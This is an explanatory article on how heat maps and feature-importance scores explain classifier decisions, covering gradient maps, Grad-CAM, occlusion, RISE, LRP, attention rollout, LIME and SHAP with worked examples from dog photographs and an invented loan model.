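# Heat maps and feature-importance scores as explanations of a classifier's decision, and what makes such an explanation good

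## What is being explained, and what do the two kinds of explanation look like?

A classifier is a computer model that assigns an input to one of several classes, such as "cat" or "dog" for a photograph, or "will repay" or "will default" for a loan application. Most classifiers now in use were trained on examples. Many contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers, and the engineers who built such a model usually cannot say why it gave a particular answer. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the research field that tries to find the reason, and two kinds of explanation have become common. For an image, software produces a heat map, or saliency map, by colouring the regions that counted most towards the answer. For an input made of named quantities, such as income and debt, software gives each quantity an importance score and shows the scores in a list or bar chart. Both kinds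 of explanation are sets of importance numbers for the parts of one input, and such a set is called an attribution.

### From features to a decision

Features are the parts of an input that can receive importance. A feature may be a single pixel, a region of a picture or a named quantity. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neural network that predicts the outcome for a patient in critical care, where age is one feature and an existing illness is another. The network is a function *f*(*x*), where *x* lists one patient's features. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called its parameters, until the output is close to the known outcome for many past patients. The aim is for the function to predict well for new patients too.

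The classifier outputs a score for each class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) writes *S*<sub>c</sub>(*I*) for the score of class *c* on image *I*. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. With only two classes, a score of 2.0 for dog and 0.5 for cat gives dog a probability of 0.82. An explanation can target either the score or the probability. Simonyan and colleagues preferred the raw score, because the probability of a class also rises when the scores of other classes fall. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) explains the probability with LIME, a method that fits a simple model to the classifier's outputs on altered copies of the input.

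In the loan model in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026), the classifier estimates the probability that an applicant will repay. The bank turns this estimate into a decision by granting the loan if it exceeds a threshold the bank has chosen. Raising the threshold reduces the number of loans to people who will default, but also turns away more people who would have repaid. Freiesleben and colleagues consider the choice of threshold an ethical decision.

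### Why the parameters do not explain the decision

Some classifiers need no separate explanation. Simonyan and colleagues start from a linear model of an image, *S*<sub>c</sub>(*I*) = *w*·*I* + *b*, which multiplies each pixel by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The weight of a pixel shows how much that pixel matters to the class. In a deep network, a pixel has no fixed weight. The image passes through many layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before, so a pixel's effect on the score depends on the other pixels. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) mentions image networks more than 200 layers deep.

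A model without layers can also be hard to understand if it is large. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, no user can be expected to understand why it was made, even if they can see every weight.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, argue that a simple model is its own best explanation, but a complex one has to be explained through a simpler model that approximates it and that a person can follow. The simpler model has to leave things out. A printout of all the weights would reflect the network more precisely than any heat map, as Boggust, Suresh and colleagues (2022) concede in *Beyond Faithfulness*, but people could not interpret it. They compare a heat map to a test accuracy score, which is also a convenient summary that omits most of the detail.

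Heat maps and feature-importance scores are usually post-hoc explanations, meaning that a separate procedure computes them after the model is finished. The ones discussed here are also local, meaning that each explains a single prediction. In the critical-care example, a global attribution would give age the same importance for every patient, while a local attribution can give it a different score for each patient. A feature that matters a lot overall may hardly matter in one case, and vice versa.

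### A dog photograph and a refused loan

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, trained a typical image classifier on photographs of cats and dogs, 4,800 of each. Such a network receives a photograph of, say, 128 by 128 pixels as 49,152 numbers, three colour values for each pixel. When given one new picture of each animal, the networks trained on the unaltered photographs ranked the two correctly about nine times in ten.

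Suppose such a network labels a photograph of a dog on a lawn "dog". An attribution algorithm gives every pixel a number. Drawing software then turns the numbers into colours, often red for high and blue for low, and overlays them half-transparently on the photograph. A developer would hope to see red over the muzzle and ears and blue over the grass, and would have reason to worry if there were red over the grass.

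A heat map depends on the class being explained as well as on the picture. Selvaraju and colleagues show this with a photograph that contains both a boxer dog and a tiger cat. Their method, Grad-CAM, combines the internal maps of an image network into a coarse picture of the regions that support a given class. It highlights only the cat for "tiger cat" and only the dog for "boxer". Some earlier methods' maps were more detailed but nearly the same for both animals.

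In the loan example, a credit model uses three features, which are income, debt and payment history. The figures here are invented. The model estimates a repayment probability of 0.70 for the average applicant and 0.42 for one particular applicant. The bank's threshold is 0.60, so it refuses her. A common form of explanation is a bar chart with a vertical line in the middle. Income has a short bar to the right of the line, +0.04, because she earns a little more than most. Debt has a longer bar to the left, −0.12, and payment history has the longest, also to the left, −0.20. Adding the three values to 0.70 gives 0.42. SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's method, produces charts like this by using a rule from game theory to divide the difference between a typical output and the actual one among the features.

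The chart does not show the threshold. Its three bars account for the difference between 0.70 and 0.42, and they would be the same if the bank had set its threshold at 0.40 and given the applicant her loan. The chart therefore explains only her score, while the refusal also depends on the threshold the bank chose.

The two explanations look different but fit the same definition. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) define an attribution as a list of numbers (*a*<sub>1</sub>, …, *a*<sub>n</sub>), one for each feature, where *a*<sub>i</sub> is the contribution of feature *i* to the prediction relative to a baseline. The baseline is a reference input that represents the absence of whatever the features contribute. They suggest a black image for object recognition; in the loan example, the baseline is the average over applicants. The list has 49,152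 entries for a dog photograph of 128 by 128 pixels and three for the loan.

### Unit, algorithm and display

"Heat map" and "feature-importance scores" are names for displays, not for two rival techniques. Each display also involves choosing the unit that receives importance and the algorithm that computes the numbers, and these choices can vary separately. Boggust and colleagues treat "saliency method" and "feature attribution method" as synonyms, and their list of twelve methods includes LIME and SHAP alongside Grad-CAM.

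LIME shows the separation best, because Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to three sorts of input in one paper.

| Input | Unit | Algorithm | Display | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient record (an illustration) | Symptom | LIME | Short list, green for and red against "flu" | Ribeiro and colleagues |
| Newsgroup post | Word | LIME | Bar chart, and the same words coloured in the text | Ribeiro and colleagues |
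| Photograph of a dog with a guitar | Patch of similar pixels | LIME | The photograph with the other patches greyed out | Ribeiro and colleagues |
| Handwritten digit | Pixel | SHAP | Red and blue map | Lundberg and Lee |
| Photograph of a cat and a dog | Cell of a coarse grid | Grad-CAM | Heat map | Selvaraju and colleagues |

In the newsgroup case, the same weights produce both displays. Sundararajan and colleagues likewise used one algorithm, Integrated Gradients, on image networks, text networks and a chemistry model. Some algorithms are limited to certain kinds of model. Grad-CAM needs the internal layout of a convolutional network, the type common in image recognition, so it cannot be applied to a three-feature credit model.

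The units an explanation is built from limit what it can express. For images, LIME uses super-pixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels, though the network itself takes in separate colour values. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that if a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", no selection of patches can explain why, since the tone is everywhere.

Preparing an explanation for display can also remove information. The credit chart keeps the sign of each number, so the applicant can see that her income helped and her debt hurt. Many heat maps lose this information. Simonyan and colleagues drew only the size of each pixel's value, as did Clark and colleagues, and Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero. When a map shows only sizes, the viewer cannot tell whether a bright patch on the lawn counted for or against "dog".

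### What people want explanations for

The literature names at least five purposes: finding faults in a model, deciding when to rely on it, recourse, contestability and scientific discovery.

Ribeiro and colleagues show how an explanation can reveal a classifier's faults, using one that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was right on 94% of test posts, but LIME gave weight to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Ribeiro and colleagues also deliberately trained a faulty classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" wherever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

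A doctor seeing a patient only has to decide whether to act on one prediction. In the flu illustration, the explanation lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor can compare this list with what she knows of the disease. Selvaraju and colleagues expect explanations to serve different purposes as models improve. While a model is weaker than people, explanations help researchers find its failures. Once it is about as good as people, users need to know how far to trust it. When it is much stronger, as in chess or Go, an explanation could teach people to make better decisions.

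Recourse is what a person affected by a decision can change to get a different one in future, while contestability is her ability to show that the decision was wrong and have it reversed. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, base the distinction on whether the decision at stake is a future or a past one. Their example of recourse is a rejected job applicant who learns that one more internship would have led to an interview. Freiesleben and colleagues base it on what the person believes. A loan applicant who seeks recourse accepts that she would probably have defaulted and wants to change that as well as the decision, while one who contests the refusal maintains that she would have repaid. For the woman with the score of 0.42, advice to pay down her debt serves recourse, and proof that the bank has someone else's late payments on her file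 serves contestability. Huang and Grote separate both from justification, which concerns whether anyone should use the model on the population at all, and there the burden of proof lies with developers and institutions.

Scientists may use an attribution to learn about what they are studying, such as a disease, with the model only as a means. Haufe and colleagues describe the hope that a model will pick up a complex interaction of genes behind a disease, one that classical statistics would miss, and that an attribution will then point to the genes. The *AI4X Roadmap* (2025), which deals with AI in scientific research, lists confirming existing knowledge and shaping the model's behaviour alongside discovery. Recourse often relies on a similar assumption about the world. Haufe and colleagues observe that advice to earn more typically presumes that a higher salary would make repayment more likely,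 not merely raise the model's estimate of it.

These purposes do not match professions neatly. In *Beyond Expertise and Roles*, Suresh, Gomez and colleagues (2021) object to schemes that assign debugging to engineers and trust to everybody else, because nearly everyone involved wants to know whether a model is biased, and patients may be well placed to report its errors. They also complain that explanation methods are often presented without saying who they are for, and so make most sense to the people who build them.

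### Where the methods came from

The best-known methods appeared within four years of each other. In November 2013, Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covered parts of an image to find which ones mattered to the classifier. A month later, Simonyan and colleagues published gradient maps, which rate each pixel by how strongly a small change in it would affect the class score. LIME followed in February 2016 and Grad-CAM in October. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients along the path from the baseline to the input, appeared in March 2017, and SHAP in May. These methods are still in use. The five methods that Clark and colleagues examined in February 2026 include Integrated Gradients and a gradient-based version of SHAP.

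## How is a heat map of an image decision computed?

To make a heat map, a developer needs a trained classifier, an image and a class, such as "dog". Some attribution algorithms measure how the class score changes when the pixels change slightly, and others combine the network's internal feature maps. An algorithm can also hide parts of the image and run the classifier again, or work backwards through the layers to divide the score among the pixels. LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients can also produce heat maps.

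### Gradient maps

The derivative of a class score with respect to a pixel is the rate at which the score changes when that pixel changes slightly and all the others stay the same. If making one pixel brighter by 0.01 raises the dog score by 0.03, the derivative is 3. The gradient is the list of these derivatives for all the pixels. Backpropagation, which engineers also use in training, computes all of them in a single backward pass through the network.

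Very close to a given image *I*<sub>0</sub>, a deep network's score behaves almost like a linear model's, with the derivatives at *I*<sub>0</sub> as the pixel weights. Simonyan and colleagues therefore used the size of a pixel's derivative as its importance. A colour pixel has three derivatives, for red, green and blue, and they used the size of the largest, ignoring sign.

A gradient map shows which pixels would change the score most if they changed slightly. These are not necessarily the pixels that produced the score. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) give saturation as one reason in *SmoothGrad*. Suppose a visible ear adds more to a network's dog score as its contrast rises, up to a maximum of one point at a contrast of 1. At a contrast of 2, a slight change doesn't affect the score, so the derivative is zero, even though removing the ear would lower the score by a whole point.

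Gradient maps also look noisy, with scattered bright dots that match the object only roughly. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the dots may be accurate, because a network might rely on scattered pixels, but they suspected that the derivatives vary sharply with tiny changes to the image. To check, they added a little random noise to an image and tracked the derivatives with respect to one pixel along the line from the original to the noisy version. The two versions looked identical to a person, and the network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives changed a lot. Most image networks contain rectified linear units (ReLUs), which pass on positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. This puts kinks in the score function, and ordinary training doesn't make its slope vary smoothly.

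SmoothGrad averages the fluctuations out. It adds random noise to the image *n* times, computes a gradient map each time and takes the mean:

*M̂*<sub>c</sub>(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *M*<sub>c</sub>(*x* + noise)

The maker of the map has to choose how much noise to add and how many noisy copies to average. Smilkov and colleagues got the best-looking maps with noise of 10–20% of the range of pixel values, though the ideal level varied from image to image, and they saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) recommends similar settings, with 5–20% noise and about 50 copies. It still treats it as uncertain whether the noise in an unsmoothed map comes from the model or from the attribution method. If it comes from the model, smoothing hides something true about the model. In either case, a SmoothGrad map shows the average sensitivity over many noisy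 copies of the photograph, rather than the sensitivity at the photograph itself.

### Guided Backpropagation

Guided Backpropagation gets a cleaner picture by changing how the backward pass handles ReLUs. The ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the unit's input was positive when the network classified the image. In the deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, of Zeiler and Fergus, the backward signal passes only if the signal itself is positive, whatever the unit's input was. Guided Backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014), applies both conditions. The table applies each rule to three units with invented numbers.

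| Input to the unit | Signal arriving from above | Plain gradient | Deconvnet | Guided Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |

The third unit was active and lowered the score. The plain gradient includes this effect, while Guided Backpropagation removes it and does the same at every such layer on the way back to the image. The result is a sharp picture of the details that feed into paths that raise the score. It no longer shows how the score would respond to a change in a pixel, and Springenberg and colleagues themselves call it an imputed version of the gradient.

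In Smilkov and colleagues' comparison, Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps, but it often failed on pictures with a uniform background and was the weakest at separating two objects in one picture. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tested two versions of the method, one that applies its rule to every ReLU in the network and one that applies it only to the ReLUs in the convolutional layers.

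### Grad-CAM

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers recording how strongly the filter's pattern appears in each place. Filters in early layers react to edges and colours, and those in later layers to larger structures such as dogs' faces. Selvaraju and colleagues use the feature maps of the last convolutional layer because these represent complex patterns and still contain information about position, which later layers discard.

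Grad-CAM first works out how much each feature map matters to the class. It computes the derivative of the class score *y*<sup>c</sup> with respect to every cell of feature map *A*<sup>k</sup> and averages over the *Z* cells:

α<sub>k</sub> = (1/*Z*) Σ<sub>i,j</sub> ∂*y*<sup>c</sup>/∂*A*<sup>k</sup><sub>ij</sub>

Then it adds up the feature maps with these weights and keeps only the positive part:

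*L*<sup>c</sup> = ReLU(Σ<sub>k</sub> α<sub>k</sub> *A*<sup>k</sup>)

Take a network with just two feature maps of two by two cells. Writing the rows of each grid one after the other, the first map is [1, 0; 0, 0], so its pattern appears only at the top left. The second is [0, 2; 0, 0], with its pattern at the top right. If the derivatives for the cells of the first map are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, their average gives a weight of 0.5. Let the weight of the second map be −0.25, meaning that its pattern counts against "dog". The weighted sum is

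0.5 × [1, 0; 0, 0] − 0.25 × [0, 2; 0, 0] = [0.5, −0.5; 0, 0]

and the ReLU turns it into [0.5, 0; 0, 0]. The evidence against "dog" at the top right was as strong as the evidence for it at the top left, but it has disappeared from the picture. That cell now looks the same as the bottom two, where the network found nothing.

Selvaraju and colleagues drop the negative values because, they argue, such regions probably belong to other classes in the picture. They found that maps made without this step located objects less well. To show what the ReLU removes, they also suggest reversing the sign of the gradients before averaging. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25 and the map becomes [0, 0.5; 0, 0], highlighting the region whose removal would make the network more confident of "dog".

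A Grad-CAM map shows where the network detected patterns that, averaged over the whole picture, raise the class score. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI scans, describes a variant called HiResCAM that skips the averaging. It multiplies each cell by its own derivative, which would give the top-left cell 0.8 instead of 0.5. The choice of layer also matters. Selvaraju and colleagues found that in a ResNet, a common type of very deep network, maps from shallower layers were much worse at telling classes apart than maps from deep layers.

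The last layer's map is coarse, however. In VGG-16, a widely used network that takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, the map has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 by 16 pixels. Software enlarges the grid by interpolation, which gives the coloured patches their smooth edges. To recover detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged map by a Guided Backpropagation map. The combination, Guided Grad-CAM, showed the stripes and pointed ears of the tiger cat and left out the dog beside it.

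### Occlusion and RISE

Occlusion requires no access to the inside of the network. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded the classifier's output at each position. In a photograph of a pomeranian (a small dog) with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply reduced the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most probable label. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature map in the top convolutional layer responded most strongly to the lettering, but the classifier's output depended most on the wheel. Looking at the most active part of a network therefore does not always show what its output depends on.

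An occlusion map shows how far the score falls when a patch of a certain size and colour covers each place in the image. A small patch may miss an object that the network can recognise from any of several parts. For example, if one ear is enough for "dog", covering either ear alone changes the score little. A large patch blurs the map. The patch also adds features to the picture, such as false edges. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) warn in *RISE* that a classifier may label an oval piece of a photograph "balloon" if it appears alone on a plain canvas. Blurring a region instead of covering it creates fewer false edges, but a good classifier can often fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings, so the score hardly changes.

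RISE hides many parts of the image at once. It multiplies the image by each of thousands of random masks, which black out some areas and leave others visible, and runs the classifier on each masked image. A pixel's importance is the average score over the masks that leave it visible. To compute this, RISE multiplies each mask by the score it produced, adds up the results and divides the sum by the number of masks times the average mask value.

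For RISE, Petsiuk and colleagues drew masks on a grid of 7 by 7 cells, keeping each cell with a probability of one half, then enlarged the masks smoothly and shifted them at random. They avoided masking pixels independently because small scattered changes can make a classifier's output vary widely and the number of possible masks would be enormous. They used 4,000 masks for VGG-16 and 8,000 for a ResNet. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) uses similar settings, with 4,000 masks of 8 by 8 cells. One RISE map explained why a network had found a cow in a photograph of sheep by locating the evidence for "cow" on the one black sheep.

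In an invented picture with two regions, a dog and a lawn, the dog score is 0.9 when both are visible, 0.8 with the dog alone, 0.2 with the lawn alone and 0.1 with neither. Occlusion gives the dog 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 and the lawn 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1. RISE gives the dog the average of 0.9 and 0.8, which is 0.85, and the lawn the average of 0.9 and 0.2, which is 0.55. The average over all four versions of the picture is 0.5, so the lawn's 0.55 is only slightly above average. The viewer has to compare RISE values across regions because a single value means little by itself.

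RISE maps also vary from run to run because the masks are random. Boggust and colleagues caution that a single map is only one of a range of possible maps, and that readers may trust it more than they should. Using more masks reduces the variation but takes longer. Occlusion is also slow. The sliding window that Petsiuk and colleagues used for comparison, 64 pixels wide and moving 8 pixels at a time, requires 441 runs of the classifier for one image. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass.

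### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the class score among the pixels. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) start at the output, where the relevance equals the score, and pass that relevance back one layer at a time. Under what they call a conservation law, the total relevance must stay the same in every layer, so the relevances of the pixels add up to the score.

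A unit *k* with relevance *R*<sub>k</sub> hands it down to its inputs in proportion to what each one contributed. If input *i* had the activation *a*<sub>i</sub> and its connection to *k* has the weight *w*<sub>ik</sub>, its share is

*R*<sub>i←k</sub> = *R*<sub>k</sub> × *a*<sub>i</sub>*w*<sub>ik</sub> / Σ<sub>h</sub> *a*<sub>h</sub>*w*<sub>hk</sub>

Suppose *k* has a relevance of 2 and two inputs, which contributed 3 and −1. The contributions add up to 2, so the inputs receive relevances of 3 and −1. Positive relevance means evidence for the class, and negative relevance means evidence against it. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* shows such maps for tissue images in red and blue, so evidence against a class stays visible, unlike in Grad-CAM.

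The simple rule produces very large scores when the contributions nearly cancel. If they were 3 and −2.9, the formula would divide by their sum, 0.1, and assign them 60 and −58. Among the alternatives, the ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator, the γ-rule gives extra weight to positive connections, and the αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. With α = 1 and β = 0, the αβ-rule ignores the negative contributions.

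| Rule | Input that contributed 3 | Input that contributed −1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple proportional rule | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| γ-rule, γ = 0.25 | 2.73 | −0.73 | 2 |
| αβ-rule, α = 1, β = 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

All three rows obey the conservation law but give different maps. Bach and colleagues acknowledge that the law alone does not guarantee a unique or meaningful result. They give the example of a rule that conserves the total but gives every pixel the same sign, so that the whole picture seems to favour whatever the classifier decided. An LRP map therefore shows one way of dividing the score among the pixels, using a rule chosen by whoever makes the map. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) adds that under some rules a pixel with no influence on the output can still receive relevance.

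Practitioners choose rules partly by the type of network and layer. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), the ε-rule works well for language models, while the αβ- and γ-rules suit convolutional layers better. *HiLRP* (2026), which adapts LRP to recent image networks, uses γ = 0.25 throughout. A higher γ makes the map less noisy but gives more weight to positive evidence.

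### Maps for vision transformers

Vision transformers classify images without convolutional layers. The original design cuts the picture into square patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a token. It also adds a class token that does not belong to any patch. In every layer, self-attention updates each token with a weighted mixture of information from all the tokens. The network then predicts the class from the final class token. A common version, ViT-B/16, divides the picture into a 14 by 14 grid of patches.

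Gradient maps, occlusion and RISE work on transformers unchanged because they need only derivatives or outputs. Grad-CAM needs a substitute for its feature maps. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) leave out the class token from the last block and arrange the patch tokens back into a grid, so that each coordinate of the token vectors gives one feature map. They can then apply the same formula, but it is less well justified. Grad-CAM grew out of a method for networks whose class score is a weighted sum of the averaged feature maps, and a transformer's class token and attention steps make the relation between the grid and the score more complicated.

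Attention rollout uses the attention weights themselves. In each layer, these weights form a table *A* that records how much each token draws on every other. A token also carries its old content forward, so rollout averages the table with the identity matrix *I*, which stands for "each token keeps itself", and multiplies the results from layer to layer:

*R*<sub>L</sub> = ½(*A*<sub>L</sub> + *I*) *R*<sub>L−1</sub>

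The heat map is the class token's row in the final table. For example, with a single layer and two patches, if the class token's attention weights are 0.2 for itself, 0.6 for the first patch and 0.2 for the second, the heat map values are 0.3 for the first patch and 0.1 for the second.

Rollout traces which patches information could have come from. Its formula doesn't include the class, so a picture of a dog and a cat gets the same map for either class. Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, accept this for their bird photographs because each contains only one labelled object. They also use a version that makes the map class-specific by weighting the attention by the gradient of the class score. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* lists three more methods that combine attention and gradients (Grad-SAM, Gradient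 Attention Rollout and GMAR) and describes plain rollout as having no theoretical justification.

LRP needs new rules for transformers because attention weights and the rescaling of tokens between layers (layer normalisation) both depend on the image, which disrupts the conservation of relevance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) describes two solutions. Some methods treat the attention weights and the rescaling as fixed for the given image and pass relevance back only through the content that the tokens exchange. AttnLRP also passes relevance through the calculation of the attention weights, so it can credit a patch for directing attention elsewhere.

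Many newer transformers lack the layout these methods were designed for. Swin, for instance, limits attention to small windows, which can leave marks along the window edges in gradient maps. Nishankar and colleagues tested seven transformer variants, including some hybrids with convolutional parts, and could compute rollout and AttnLRP for only one of them, ViT-B/16. *HiLRP* extends relevance propagation to such designs. However, it also reports that if the software misses one type of normalisation layer, the relevance of every token sums to exactly zero and the deeper layers' maps are corrupted, with no error message.

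### From numbers to colours

The last step is choosing the colour scale, which can change a viewer's impression as much as the algorithm does. Smilkov and colleagues found that gradient maps usually contain a few pixels with far higher values than the rest. If the brightest colour represents the highest value, almost everything else turns black. So they capped the scale at the 99th percentile, which gives the top one per cent of pixels the same brightest colour.

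The maker of the map must also decide whether to keep the sign of each derivative. For white digits on black, the sign is informative, because a positive derivative means that a brighter pixel supports the digit. In ordinary photographs the sign often depends on the background, since a dark ball on a bright wall gives negative derivatives and a white ball on a dark wall gives positive ones. Smilkov and colleagues got clearer maps for such photographs by showing only the absolute value of the derivative.

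Software also commonly stretches each map to fill the whole colour range. A Grad-CAM map of [0.5, 0; 0, 0] and one of [0.05, 0; 0, 0] then look identical, so a viewer cannot use colour to compare the strength of the evidence in two pictures.

Some methods multiply the derivatives by the pixel values before drawing the map. In a linear model, the product is each pixel's contribution to the score. Multiplying also makes the map look sharper, but some of that sharpness may come from edges in the photograph itself. If black has the value zero, a black ball on a white background is never highlighted, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball.

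## How are feature-importance scores computed?

LIME, SHAP and Integrated Gradients are the best-known algorithms for computing feature-importance scores. LIME and the general form of SHAP hide some of the features, run the classifier again and record how the output changes, so they work on any classifier. Integrated Gradients uses derivatives, so it does not work on models such as decision trees, whose output changes in jumps.

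The hand calculations below use a new, invented credit model that has only two features, income and debt, and gives one applicant a score of 0.20. To hide a feature, the software replaces the applicant's value with other applicants' values and averages the resulting scores.

| Features known | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.60 |
| Debt only | 0.40 |
| Income and debt | 0.20 |

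### LIME

LIME fits a small linear model to the classifier's outputs around one input. Ribeiro and colleagues set out the procedure in these steps:

1. Write the input *x* as a list of ones, one for each feature a person can understand, such as a word in a text or a patch of an image.
2. Make perturbed copies by switching a random selection of the ones to zero, which hides those features.
3. Run the classifier *f* on each copy *z* and record the output.
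4. Give each copy a weight that falls with its distance *D* from the original, π(*z*) = exp(−*D*(*x*, *z*)²/σ²). The number σ is the kernel width.
5. Find the linear model *g* that makes the weighted squared error Σ π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² as small as possible while using at most *K* features, and report its coefficients as the importance scores.

To limit an explanation to *K* features, LIME first selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to exactly zero, and then refits their coefficients by ordinary least squares. In 2016, a laptop took under three seconds to explain one prediction of a 1,000-tree model using 5,000 altered copies of the input. Explaining one prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes.

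The kernel width determines how far a copy can be from the original and still influence the result. The credit example has only four versions of the application. If LIME samples each version equally often and *D*² is the number of hidden features, the coefficients are as follows.

| Kernel width σ | Income | Debt | Score that *g* gives the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.19 | −0.39 | 0.20 |
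| 1 | −0.12 | −0.32 | 0.22 |
| Very large | −0.05 | −0.25 | 0.28 |

With a narrow kernel, the version with both features hidden hardly counts. LIME then compares the full application with the versions that lack one feature, and income's coefficient is close to 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20. With a very wide kernel, all four versions count equally and income's coefficient is a quarter of that size. The linear model also fits the applicant less well, scoring her 0.28 instead of the classifier's 0.20. No linear model can match all four scores, because the effect of income depends on whether the debt is known. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well *g* fits the perturbed copies and showing the user the result.

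Sampling also makes the coefficients vary somewhat between runs, because each run draws different copies. Twenty features can be hidden in more than a million combinations, and 5,000 copies cover only a small part of them. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME "fairly robust to sampling noise" because distant copies carry little weight. But a narrow kernel also reduces the number of copies that have much influence on the coefficients. With σ = 1 and the distance used above, a copy with ten hidden features has about 1/8,000 of the weight of a copy with one, so the coefficients depend on the few copies close to the original.

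LIME's default implementation also sorts features into bands before fitting, according to *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021), and a user may not notice this step. A coefficient for income then describes the effect of being in the applicant's income band rather than the effect of earning slightly more. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025) surveys the many proposed modifications to LIME, grouped by the step they change.

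### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a rule for dividing the joint payoff of a cooperative game among its players. SHAP applies this rule by treating the features as the players and the difference between the applicant's score and the average score as the payoff. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* traces the idea of explaining single predictions this way to work before SHAP by Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who estimated the values by sampling instead of going through every subset of features.

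The rule needs a value function *v*(*S*), which gives the payoff when only the features in the set *S* take part. Lundberg and Lee define it as the model's expected output when those features are known, E[*f*(*X*) | *X*<sub>S</sub> = *x*<sub>S</sub>]. With *n* features in all, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S</sub> [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*)]

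where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the change in the average score when feature *i* joins the known features. The first is the share of all possible orderings of the features in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*. A Shapley value is therefore the average effect of revealing a feature, taken over every order in which the features could be revealed.

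Two features have only two orders.

| Order | Change from income | Change from debt |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.60 − 0.50 = +0.10 | 0.20 − 0.60 = −0.40 |
| Debt, then income | 0.20 − 0.40 = −0.20 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average (Shapley value) | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The two values add up to −0.30, which is the difference between the applicant's 0.20 and the average of 0.50.

Income raises the score by 0.10 on its own and lowers it by 0.20 once the debt is known. A real model might behave like this if high earners with heavy debts had often defaulted in its training data. A bar chart would show only −0.05 for income, which would suggest a small negative effect. A feature that lowered the score by 0.05 in every circumstance would receive the same number. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes an extension, the Shapley–Taylor interaction index, that also scores groups of features.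 Here it would give income +0.10, debt −0.10 and the pair −0.30. These explanations can be long, since a model with twenty features has 190 pairs.

Lundberg and Lee justify the use of Shapley values with a uniqueness theorem about explanations that give each feature a score and add the scores up. They require the sum to match the model's output for the input being explained, and a missing feature to have a score of zero. They also require that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are known, that feature's score must not fall. Only Shapley values meet all three. In the credit example, LIME with a wide kernel fails the first requirement, because its linear model gives 0.28 instead of 0.20.

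The same paper shows that LIME's regression produces Shapley values if a different weighting replaces its kernel. A version with *k* of the *n* features known gets the weight

(*n* − 1) / [C(*n*, *k*) × *k* × (*n* − *k*)]

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *n*. The weight is infinite when all features or none are known, which forces the linear model to give exactly 0.20 and 0.50 in those two cases. The coefficients are then −0.05 and −0.25. With ten features, a version with one known feature weighs 70 times as much as a version with five, and so does a version with nine. LIME's own weights, by contrast, fall steadily as more features disappear. Lundberg and Lee describe LIME's choice of kernel as heuristic and call their version Kernel SHAP.

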